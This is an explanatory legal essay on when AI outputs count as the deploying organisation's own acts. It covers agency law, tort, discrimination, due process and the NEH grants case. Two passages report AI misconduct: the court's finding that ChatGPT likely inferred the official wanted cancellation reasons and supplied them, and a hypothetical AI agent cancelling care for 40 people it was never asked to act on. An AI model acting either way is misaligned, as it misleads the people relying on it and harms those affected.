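# When an AI output counts as the deployer's own act: the legal doctrines

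## The people, the software and the legal terms

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a welfare payment, to answer customers and, increasingly, to carry out tasks without a person involved at each step. When such a system harms somebody, a court may have to decide whether the harmful act was legally the organisation's, the software supplier's or nobody's. American courts mostly apply rules much older than the software, which come from agency law (the law of people who act for others), tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), anti-discrimination statutes and the Constitution.

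An invented case will illustrate the terms. A county pays for home care for 3,000 disabled adults, but its budget now covers only 2,800. The benefits office licenses a ranking model from a software company. The head of the office decides that the 200 people best able to cope alone will lose their care. An analyst writes the instruction sent to the model with each file: "Rate from 0 to 100 how well this person would manage without paid help." A senior official receives the list of the 200 highest scores and approves it. One of the people on the list is Ms Ortega, who cannot bathe or cook alone. Two weeks later her carer stops coming. The file summary given to the model left out her latest hospital stay, and the only reason stated in the county's letter is "reassessment".

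The score is the output, which here means anything an AI system produces, including recommendations, text and actions. The county is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own affairs, and the software company is the vendor.

People made choices at four points before the care stopped. Somebody chose the tool, and could have asked the vendor how it performed on home-care files. The head of the office, without the model, set the criterion, ability to cope alone, and the cut-off at 200. The analyst wrote the prompt, and its wording affected who was selected. "Manage without paid help" raises the score of anyone with a daughter next door, and a prompt about medical need would have produced a different 200. Then the official approved the result. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) relied on much the same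 choices when she treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own. Officials in that case had used the chatbot to pick humanities grants for cancellation.

The approval needs the most care, because an official who has ten minutes to review 200 names and no access to the files decides little by signing. McMahon gave no weight to an agency head's name on letters that other people had drafted and sent.

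### Three questions that people run together

Ms Ortega's lawyer has to establish whose act the ranking was. This legal step, called attribution, treats an output as the act, statement or decision of a person. A court may attribute the same output to both the deployer and the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let a rejected job applicant pursue the company that supplied the screening software, and observed that employers cannot escape liability by delegating their hiring.

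Attributing an act to the county does not settle whether the act was unlawful. Counties may cut budgets, and may use fairly crude tests to do it. So even if the county concedes that the ranking was its own decision, Ms Ortega still needs a rule that the county broke, such as a benefits statute that fixes who qualifies, a ban on discrimination, or a constitutional right to a fair procedure. Likewise, showing that a score is absurd does not establish who is legally responsible for it.

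Who finally pays is a separate matter again, and contracts settle much of it. The county's licence may oblige the vendor to reimburse it for claims, or may cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. Neither clause is Ms Ortega's concern, because she never signed the contract; it moves the cost around after she has won. Between private companies, English law takes a similar line. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises a legal statement of July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, and reports that contract will generally be the main way of dividing liability along an AI supply chain. (The statement leaves out the use of AI by public authorities, so it would not cover the county.)

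A court can cancel the county's decision without awarding money, so that the office has to restore the care or decide again properly. In the grants case, McMahon similarly reasoned that she could set the cancellations aside, with money perhaps following later, but that an order that in substance enforced a payment obligation might need a separate suit in another court.

### Direct liability, vicarious liability and the legal agent

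Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong. If the county bought the model without checking that it worked on home-care files, or set up an approval step that nobody could complete in the time allowed, the fault is the county's own.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that somebody else committed, usually an employer's liability for an employee's wrong, and it does not require the liable party to be at fault. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is part of a summary of American common law that courts often follow, although it does not bind them. Under its rule, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit while doing assigned work or otherwise acting under its control, but not for those an employee commits during an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's.

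Section 1983 is the statute behind most federal civil rights suits against local government. Since 1978 the Supreme Court has read it to make a county liable only for its own policy or custom, never simply because the county employs the wrongdoer. If Ms Ortega sued the county for damages under section 1983, her lawyer would probably base the claim on the purchase, the criterion and the prompt, because these are easier to present as policy than one official's haste.

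A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, with the consent of both and under the principal's control. The relationship matters to outsiders because the agent has power to affect the principal's legal relations; lawyers and their clients are a typical pair (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Companies count as persons for this purpose, so a vendor can be a deployer's legal agent.

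An agent binds its principal when it has authority, either because the principal gave it or because the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to get out of a deal or a liability tend to argue either that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority.

### Software that goes by the name of agent

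In the software industry, an AI agent is software that takes steps towards a goal with little human direction. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, define it by its capacity to change the state of its environment, whereas the text or image from an ordinary model does nothing until a person acts on it. If the county used a newer system that ranked the files, logged in to the payments database, cancelled 200 care packages and emailed the letters, that system would be an AI agent. It would not be the county's legal agent, even if a contract called it one.

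Consent is the plainest difference. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency rests on mutual consent. Software is in use because one party built it and, often, another deployed it. A legal agent also owes loyalty and has something to lose. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal authorises up to $100 for an overnight delivery and the agent spends $150. If the agent had no authority to overspend, the agent owes the extra $50. Nobody can collect that money from a program, and the penalties that keep human agents in line, up to criminal punishment, have no effect on it.

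Under the Restatement's commentary, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a computer program therefore cannot be a principal or an agent. Powell describes the program as a mere instrumentality, or tool, of the person using it. Under this instrument rule, what software does counts as done by whoever uses it.

Vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer who is a legal person, so on the English statement's reasoning nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself. Whittaker adds that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who acted wrongfully while using AI. If the software is not a legal person, the deployer also cannot blame it as a separate wrongdoer. The claimant therefore has to bring a direct claim against the county, a claim that depends on something its staff did, or a claim against the vendor.

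*Governing AI Agents* treats the Restatement's position as the apparent consensus but records conflicting views among scholars. It suggests reconciling them by treating agency as a continuum, so that the case for applying agency doctrine grows with the system's autonomy. The proposal has some appeal for the county's newer system, which does a good deal of what a human caseworker would do. But more autonomy does not give software the ability to consent, which the legal definition of agency requires, or assets of its own, which the penalties depend on.

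### Discrimination and due process

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination on a protected ground such as race, sex or age. The plaintiff has to point to facts that suggest intent. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday, it explained that a defendant's knowledge that its policy would hurt one group more than others is not enough. If the county's analyst had told the model to raise the scores of claimants with foreign surnames, that would have been disparate treatment.

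A disparate impact claim doesn't require intent. It arises when a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and the defendant cannot adequately justify it. In an employment case, the plaintiff starts by showing a significant disparity, identifying the specific practice, and connecting the two. Suppose the county's model gives high scores to people with few recorded doctor's visits, and one ethnic group in the county sees doctors less often because the clinics are far away. The pattern might support a claim even though nobody meant any harm, but only under a statute that allows disparate impact claims. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires intent.

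Due process is the constitutional rule that government may not take away life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment applies it to the federal government and the Fourteenth to states and counties. It generally does not apply to private companies. Continuing benefits that a person qualifies for by law count as property, and a fair procedure normally means notice of the reasons and a real chance to contest them before someone impartial. Ms Ortega's one-word letter is a due process problem even if her score was accurate.

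### What a ruling proves at each stage

How much a ruling establishes about a company's AI depends on when in the lawsuit it comes. News reports tend to say that the court "ruled against" the AI, even though the ruling may have established very little about it.

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, and the defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then takes the factual allegations as true, without requiring proof, and asks whether they state a plausible claim, meaning one that is more than merely possible but need not be probable. In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate impact claims against Workday proceed past this stage. The court decided, for that case, that a vendor can be liable as an employer's legal agent, but it did not decide whether the software had in fact disadvantaged anybody. If a judge grants the motion,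 the claim fails even on the plaintiff's version of events, though the judge may let the plaintiff try again with better allegations.

A plaintiff who cannot wait may ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds things in place while the suit goes on. The judge has to predict who is likely to win, sometimes on very little evidence, and can be wrong. In the humanities grants litigation, McMahon found in 2025 that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that the officials who chose the grants lacked legal power to do so. In May 2026, with emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony available, she granted them judgment on that claim.

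During discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. In a case about an AI output, the prompt, the scores and the approval records often first come to light at this stage. After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment. The judge grants the motion only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that could affect the outcome, and must draw all reasonable inferences in favour of the side opposing it.

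In the county case, if the system's log records a single approval of all 200 names four minutes after the list arrived, and the official admits that she opened no files, a jury has nothing to decide about the review and the judge can apply the law. If she instead testifies that she worked through paper copies over the weekend, the judge may find that hard to believe, but weighing her word against the log is a job for trial. So a grant of summary judgment is strong evidence of what happened and of how that judge reads the law, while a denial establishes only that the parties still have a factual dispute to resolve at trial.

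Even a full win before a trial judge binds only the parties. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. An appeals court's decision binds the trial courts beneath it. The losing side can usually appeal a final judgment, so a reader who wants to rely on one should check whether it was appealed and how the appeal ended.

Most disputes never get that far, because the parties settle. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claim, usually for money, and the defendant commonly denies wrongdoing. In a class action, the judge must approve the terms as fair to the absent class members, but that approval is not a finding that the defendant broke the law. If the county paid Ms Ortega $40,000 and switched the model off, the next claimant's lawyer could learn something about how the county rated its chances but would have no ruling to cite.

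## Finding the legal rule that makes an output the deployer's own

Ms Ortega's lawyer can try five rules and plead several together. The instrument rule comes first because it requires the least proof.

### The instrument rule

A claimant who relies on the instrument rule must prove that the defendant ran the program in its own affairs and that the program produced the disputed output. It does not matter whether anyone at the defendant intended, foresaw or read the output.

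In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held State Farm to a car insurance policy that its computer had revived by mistake. Alfred Bockhorst, who lived in Kansas, let the policy lapse in August 1969 by not paying the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October, he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, then went to see Dame and told him about the accident. Dame collected the letter at about 1 p.m. and sent the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when the payment had reached him.

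By Monday the news had passed from Dame to the claims adjuster and then to the claims superintendent, who warned the head of the division that issued policies. While the claims staff were still investigating, that division processed the cheque by computer as usual. The computer had no data on the accident or the time of payment, and it issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, some 44 minutes before the crash. State Farm mailed the notice on 10 October. On 18 November it told Bockhorst that his cover had begun only at 1 p.m., when Dame picked up the payment, and it later refunded his premiums.

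State Farm asked the court to declare that it owed nothing. The issue was waiver. Under Kansas law a party waives a right by intentionally giving it up with full knowledge of the facts, and State Farm denied both the knowledge and the intention. It argued that the division that issued the policy had not heard of the accident until the cheque was already in the system, and that the reinstatement came from the "inexorable processes of a computer". On knowledge, Judge Murrah replied that a company must answer for what any of its departments knows. The adjuster and the claims superintendent knew of the accident by 6 October, four days before the notice went out. On intention, he wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm had conceded that the payment would never have entered the computer if Dame had reported the accident, so the reinstatement was avoidable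 and the errors behind it were human.

Ms Ortega's file has a similar flaw, since somebody left her latest hospital stay out of the summary. If another county office held the hospital record, her lawyer can cite Bockhorst by analogy to argue that the county knew about the stay.

Murrah also reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions that people give it. That was a fair description of an insurer's program in 1969. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains, ordinary software has a finite set of possible responses, and an engineer can analyse the program to find an error. A large language model has no such list of possible responses. A deployer could therefore argue that Bockhorst applies only to programs whose mistakes come from what a person entered.

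The Restatement's drafters left less room for that argument. Their comment e to section 1.04 classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. She says that if a program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's position under agency law is the same as with any other broken instrument. However, the drafters limited their comment to programs "at present". Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, argues that they had only simple automated programs in mind, and that systems able to react to unanticipated events need a different rule.

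Attribution is often enough in a contract dispute like Bockhorst's, because reinstating the policy bound the insurer. A negligence claim also requires carelessness. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has still driven into the wall, but may not have been careless. The rule also doesn't establish a discriminatory motive, which a claim of intentional discrimination requires. It can also be unclear who the user is. For instance, when a vendor runs the software on its own servers and sends the deployer only the scores, both may be users.

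### Adoption and ratification

A claimant who argues adoption has to prove that somebody who received the program's output, and had the power to decide, took it as the organisation's own reason or decision. The evidence is usually documentary, such as a spreadsheet whose ranking reappears unchanged in the list of people to cut. The judge in the humanities grants case relied on evidence of this kind when she attributed ChatGPT's answers to the government.

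An official may reply that she reached her own view. That helps a deployer prove that its process was careful, but the decision was still the county's, whether she studied each file or clicked through the list.

Ratification is an older and stricter doctrine, which lawyers sometimes plead when they mean adoption. The American Law Institute defines it as affirming someone else's earlier act so that it takes effect as if an authorised agent had done it. The person who affirms must generally know the material facts, and whoever did the act must have been an agent or claimed to be one. In a Ninth Circuit case that the American Law Institute describes, a firm called AC Referral sent an unauthorised advertising text message, and the recipient sued five other companies, arguing that they had ratified it. The court held that they could not have ratified it because AC Referral was not their agent.

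On that reasoning, nobody can ratify what a program did, since a program cannot be an agent. A deployer can still ratify the acts of the people around the program. If one of the vendor's engineers cancelled Ms Ortega's care without permission, and the county learned of it and kept the savings, the county would have ratified the engineer's act. The facts of Bockhorst also resemble ratification, because State Farm knew what had happened and kept the premium for more than five weeks. The court decided the case on waiver, so it did not have to treat the computer as anybody's agent.

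The argument for adoption is weakest when no person saw the output before it took effect. If software cancels a care package overnight, the deployer has not adopted the cancellation until someone finds out about it and lets it stand.

### Vicarious liability by analogy with employees

To hold an employer liable under section 2.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the claimant must prove the employment, the employee's tort and the connection between the tort and the job. Applying this rule to AI by analogy means treating software that does a clerk's work as the clerk. Ayres and Balkin (2024) give the best reason for doing so in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, arguing that people generally should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

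The analogy fails under current law because a program is not a legal person and so cannot be the wrongdoer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses proposals to impose legal duties on AI agents, partly by working out what a "reasonable robot" would do. Under such duties, an AI agent could be the wrongdoer, but imposing them would require new law.

Comparing software to an employee also carries a risk for the claimant. An employer is not liable for an employee's independent course of conduct, which lawyers call a frolic, and a deployer whose software did something bizarre would be quick to call that a frolic too. DeMott rejects the comparison, but she can do so because she treats software as an instrument. A claimant who insists that the software was like an employee cannot rely on that reasoning.

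It is usually better to look for a mistake by a human employee. If the analyst wrote a careless prompt, or a clerk left the hospital stay out of the summary, ordinary vicarious liability may apply. Because section 1983 does not allow vicarious liability, this claim would fall under state law and be subject to whatever immunity the state gives its counties.

### Duties that cannot be delegated

Some duties stay with the person who owes them, even when someone else does the work. Under section 7.06 of the Restatement, a principal with a duty under law or contract to protect someone cannot avoid liability by delegating the task, whether or not the delegate is an agent. The claimant has to identify the duty and show that the deployer owed it and did not perform it. She can then largely ignore whose act the output was, because her complaint is that the deployer failed in its own duty.

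*Court Says Database Alone Can't Decide Medical Reimbursement Costs* (Claims Journal, 2007) reports another example involving State Farm, this time in Colorado. Pauline Reyher was hurt in a car accident, and her policy obliged the insurer to pay "all reasonable and necessary expenses" for medical care. State Farm ran her surgeon's bill through a database that compared doctors' charges for similar services in a region, and paid less than he had charged. The Colorado Court of Appeals held that it was unreasonable to rely on the database alone. The surgeon was the only orthopaedic surgeon in his area, so a regional comparison may have had little data to draw on. State Farm had promised to pay what was reasonable in Reyher's case, and other doctors' charges did not settle that.

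This rule's weakness is that it depends on what the duty requires. Many duties require only a result or reasonable care, and a deployer can fulfill them with software. Using a machine is not itself a breach unless a statute or contract calls for a person's judgment. An insurer that used the same database as a starting point, and then had somebody consider the surgeon's reasons for charging more, would be much harder to sue.

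### Certification by signature

Courts have sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who files a signed paper in federal court certifies under this rule that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Anyone seeking a sanction must show that the paper was baseless and that the inquiry was inadequate. How a false passage got into the paper matters only as evidence of whether the inquiry was reasonable.

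*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York on 22 June 2023, made the problem famous. Lawyers had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in its entry for *Mata*.

At the end of 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). The database covers only cases in which a court noticed the invented citations and wrote about them, so the count is a poor guide to how many go unnoticed. It also includes cases involving people representing themselves, who often receive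 only a warning.

Paying for a specialist tool has not been a defence. In *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, the Sixth Circuit disqualified a lawyer without pay and referred the matter to the bar. The lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research assistant from the legal research service Westlaw, and Charlotin lists one invented work of commentary and two false quotations. Tools of this type look up real documents before answering, but they still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The library also notes that one state has amended its court rules to require filings to include verification that their authorities exist and are accurately cited.

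Courts often punish lawyers more heavily for concealing fake citations than for filing them. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases in a suit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal judge asked her for copies and received 1,395 pages that did not contain them. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a hearing. He fined her $7,500 but declined to hold her client in contempt. The suspension also covered neglect of other clients, so it doesn't show what penalty the four invented cases alone would have brought.

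A Delaware ruling the same month reached the opposite result. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). In New York, a lawyer who had already received case-ending sanctions gave his opponents the "runaround" over payment, and the judge ordered him to pay them nearly $39,000 (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

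Outside the courts, the rule applies only where a law treats a signature as a promise that somebody checked the document. Most signatures on routine letters carry no such promise. And the sanction falls on the signer, so it may do little for a person the organisation harmed.

### Whether to treat the software as a legal agent

The five rules don't settle what the law should call the software, and the best test of the competing answers is a failure that nobody could predict. Suppose the county moves to the newer system, the AI agent that works directly in the payments database, and one night it cancels care for 40 people who were never on the list. The log doesn't contain a reason, and neither the vendor nor the county could have predicted the failure.

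Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company is responsible for what its human writers publish and for contracts its human agents sign. They argue that if it could avoid responsibility for the same work when software did it, it would have a strong incentive to replace people with machines. They accept that this liability may make some AI services unprofitable, because they think nobody has to accommodate untrustworthy systems.

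They would plainly want the county to answer for the 40 cancellations. But if the software is literally an agent, the county, as its principal, can argue that it exceeded its authority, because nobody authorized it to cancel those 40 packages. If the program is treated as an instrument, the county has no such defense. The county connected it to the payments database, so the cancellations are the county's own, whether or not anyone predicted them.

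The disagreement matters most when the 40 sue for negligence, because attribution alone does not prove carelessness. Ayres and Balkin would judge the people who design and use AI by objective standards, which do not depend on what anybody actually had in mind. These include negligence and strict liability, and fiduciary work would call for the highest care. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect human liberty, for example so that fear of a lawsuit does not silence a speaker, and that software has no liberty to protect.

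They would also presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. That presumption does not help with a failure that nobody could foresee, but their requirement of reasonable care does, because it covers the choice to use the software at all. The county may have been unable to foresee these 40 cancellations, but it could foresee that a system of this kind would sometimes do something inexplicable, and it let the system stop people's care without a person confirming each case. A jury could easily find that careless. If the county had required confirmation, tested the system and still suffered an unforeseeable failure, a negligence standard might leave the 40 people without damages, although they could still ask a court to restore their care.

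*Governing AI Agents* doubts whether foreseeability is a suitable requirement when agents are so unpredictable and so little of what they do is visible. It proposes a standard of care from agency law instead, with a stricter one for agents built for a particular field. But it concedes that the best-resourced companies might then avoid specialised agents, leaving them to companies that build less reliable ones. *Acting with AI* (2026) objects that judges and juries mostly lack the machine-learning expertise to decide whether an output was reasonable. It proposes judging the design instead, including whether the system has to obtain confirmation and keeps logs from which people can reconstruct what happened. The objection is stronger for some outputs than others. Judges and juries can see that cancelling care for the wrong 40 people was a mistake without understanding neural networks, but they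 would need expertise to decide whether better training would have prevented it.

Some scholars would go further and make software a legal person. Powell favours recognising autonomous systems directly or, failing that, letting software control a limited liability company with no human members. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, observe that several states' laws already allow an AI system to run such a company, but oppose personhood. They argue that the law uses intent largely to allocate responsibility, so courts can attribute a program's apparent purposes to its human principals, as electronic-transactions statutes already do for contracts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* warns that describing software as if it were human could lead to liability shields. Air Canada had already tried a version of that defence before a Canadian tribunal, calling its chatbot a separate legal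 entity. If a company with no assets "employed" the county's software, that would be a real obstacle for the 40.

The instrument rule and Ayres and Balkin's objective standards fit together better than either fits with treating software as a legal agent. The instrument rule attributes the act to the deployer, and the standards decide whether the people behind it were at fault, so a claimant gains little from also calling the program an agent.

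### The county case under the five rules

The table returns to the original facts, in which the model only ranked the files and an official approved the list. The last column is a judgment about how a court would probably respond.

| Rule | What Ms Ortega must prove | The county's best answer | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument rule | The county ran the model on her file for its own budget cut, and the score put her on the list | A crude ranking is not unlawful in itself | The ranking is the county's act, but she still needs a law that the county broke |
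| Adoption and ratification | The official took the list of 200 as the county's decision, and the letters followed from it | The official reviewed the names and made up her own mind | Adoption succeeds on either account; ratification matters only if a person at the vendor acted without authority |
| Vicarious liability | An employee, such as the analyst or whoever summarised her file, was careless at work | Software is not an employee, and state law may make the county immune | The claim fails for the model and may succeed for the employee under state law |
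| Duties that cannot be delegated | A statute or the Constitution obliged the county to assess her properly or give real reasons, and it did neither | No law requires a person to do the assessment | This is her strongest claim if she finds the duty, because the duty is also the law that the county broke |
| Certification by signature | Some law makes the official's approval a promise that she had checked the files | The approval was an internal step with no such legal effect | The claim fails unless a benefits law or regulation attaches that promise to the approval |

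## Challenging a government decision under the Constitution

Ms Ortega still has to show that the county broke a law, and because the county is a public body, that law can be the Constitution. In her 7 May 2026 judgment for the plaintiffs in the humanities grants case, McMahon worked out how an AI output fits into a constitutional claim.

### How two officials chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that Congress set up in 1965 to fund research, teaching and public programmes in history, literature and similar fields. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. The President had told agencies in January to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Agency staff rated each grant made since January 2021 high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection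 with DEI and a few related subjects.

Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Melting Pot" and "Gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

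To find more grants to cancel, Fox went back to those that staff had marked N/A. He pasted the short description of each one into ChatGPT with a standard prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI ..." He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never opened the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, a project to digitise Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. McMahon thought it likely enough that the model had inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel, and had supplied them.

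Fox copied the explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. One version of the cancellation letter gave the agency's "needs and priorities" as the reason and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

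### Whose classification it was

The plaintiffs were scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual scholars. They won on free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal power over the grants. The government answered the first two claims by arguing, in effect, that ChatGPT was responsible for any improper sorting. McMahon rejected that argument under each right for different reasons, and the difference matters for future challengers.

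Under the First Amendment, the government may choose its own messages, and Congress may limit what a programme pays for. But once the government funds private people to express their own ideas, it may not take the money back because it dislikes their viewpoint. These grants paid for private expression. The grantees could copyright their work, and the agency's terms included a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own. Congress had not excluded DEI from funding, and the statute directs the agency to support work that reflects the culture of minority and tribal communities.

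The judge compared blaming ChatGPT to the excuse of Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, that the devil made her do it. Officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test, which was whether a grant related "at all" to DEI. That test sorted grants by viewpoint before ChatGPT answered anything, so the plaintiffs could win without showing that its answers were wrong. In 2016 the Supreme Court let a police officer sue over a demotion for political activity that his superiors wrongly believed he had engaged in, and a concert archive mistaken for DEI is in much the same position. ChatGPT's most obvious mistakes did make the government look careless.

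The judge also relied on adoption. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", yet neither he nor the government's lawyers had identified a single grant for which he read the rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. In the free speech part of the opinion, the adoption reasoning mostly reinforces the point about the prompt.

Adoption matters much more under equal protection, because Fox asked ChatGPT about DEI, not about race, religion or sex. He did nothing to stop the model from relying on those traits, and hundreds of its explanations gave one of them as the only reason. It flagged a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. It also flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. It did not flag a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, because that programme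 "focuses on veterans".

When a government expressly sorts people by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a rule narrowly fitted to it. Sorting by sex faces a somewhat lighter test. An express classification satisfies the intent requirement, so a challenger need not prove hostility. In McMahon, the government said its cancellations rewarded merit and cut waste. The court held that they failed even the most lenient test, because a project's focus on Chinese American rather than West Texan veterans has nothing to do with merit or waste.

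The judge concluded that when officials adopt AI-generated classifications in official action, the classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". This adoption test reaches further than the point about choosing the tool, because it covers grounds that the model introduced and no official requested. But the challenger has to show that the output affected the decision. The judge found that the injury came from the government's use of the classifications to decide which grants to end, so a racial explanation that no one read and that changed nothing would not be enough.

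The test was easy to apply in the grants case because ChatGPT had written out its reasons. Ms Ortega's model produced only a number. If the county adopts a score of 84, it adopts nothing that mentions race, even if race influenced the score. To win on equal protection, her lawyer would have to prove that somebody at the county meant to disadvantage a group. A language model's written explanation may not give the true cause of its answer, but that did not matter in the grants case because Fox copied the explanation itself into the list.

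Congress had given authority over the grants to the agency's chairperson, acting with the advice of a council of private citizens, and had given DOGE none. DOGE would have lacked legal power over the grants even if Fox had picked them by hand instead of using ChatGPT.

### What the ruling leaves open

Officials in this case agreed with the model. When a lawyer asked Fox whether the Colfax documentary was really DEI, he said yes, because it was "focused on a singular race". So the judge did not have to decide what happens when an official disagrees with the model.

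Some versions of that case look easy. If Fox had read a thousand explanations and rejected three hundred, the other seven hundred would still have been the government's, because he set the test and kept the results. The case is harder if an official thinks the model's explanation is nonsense but cancels the grant for another reason, such as the project being two years late. If a court believes her, she has not adopted the explanation, and the challenger can rely only on the prompt. McDonald's objections don't settle this harder case, because he disagreed with several of the rationales but had no practical power to act on his disagreement.

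It is also unclear how much of the outcome depended on AI. The Detection Codes were express classifications that Fox wrote himself. A spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" listed 1,295 awards with money still unspent, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with a clean slate. McMahon held that cancelling grants because of their association with the previous administration was a separate First Amendment violation, and she certified a subclass for people whose grants were cancelled without a DEI label. If Fox had never used ChatGPT, the plaintiffs would probably still have won most of what they did. A government lawyer in a later case will therefore argue that the passages on adoption were unnecessary to the result. The plaintiff can reply that the government raised ChatGPT as a defence, so the judge had to address it.

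The two motives also raise a problem of causation. The judge counted 1,057 grants that ended because of a DEI label "and that basis alone", but she also found that officials uniformly flagged the grants for being Biden-era awards. Those findings are hard to reconcile. The conflict made no difference here because both reasons were unconstitutional, but it would if the second reason were lawful. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a public employer can defeat a claim that it punished speech by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

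The equal protection holding also has a weak point. Fox sorted projects by the people they studied, not by who the grantees were, so a white historian could lose a grant for a book about Black civil rights. McMahon treated this as sorting by race. That seems to describe what Fox did accurately, but an appeals court might ask whose equal treatment was at stake.

That court is the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, describes the equal protection question as before the court in its undated page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Since the plaintiffs won on that question, the government must have appealed it. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal over closed offices and programmes, which they were still pursuing after the judgment, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the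 Arts Funding*, a statement by ACLS, the lead plaintiff. News of a decision in "the grants appeal" could refer to either appeal.

The Second Circuit could also overturn the judgment without discussing ChatGPT. The Tucker Act sends most contract claims for money against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims. In a 2025 emergency order about research grants, Justice Barrett, who had the deciding vote, concluded that a federal district court probably could not hear challenges to the grant terminations themselves. McMahon distinguished that case because it arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for suing federal agencies, while the plaintiffs before her relied on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of legal authority. If the appeals court disagrees, her reasoning on adoption would stand only as one judge's opinion. Ms Ortega would not face this obstacle, because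 the Tucker Act covers only claims against the federal government.

### When nobody disputes whose decision it was

In two earlier cases, public bodies relied on commercial scores and did not seriously contest that the decisions were theirs. The people affected complained that they could not examine the scores. This is a due process argument, and it is much closer to Ms Ortega's.

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly with scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from their pupils' progress on tests. A teacher could lose their job over a low score. SAS treated its formulas as trade secrets, and the district did not check the results. If a teacher found a mistake in the data, the district would not promptly correct the score, because a correction meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change other teachers' scores.

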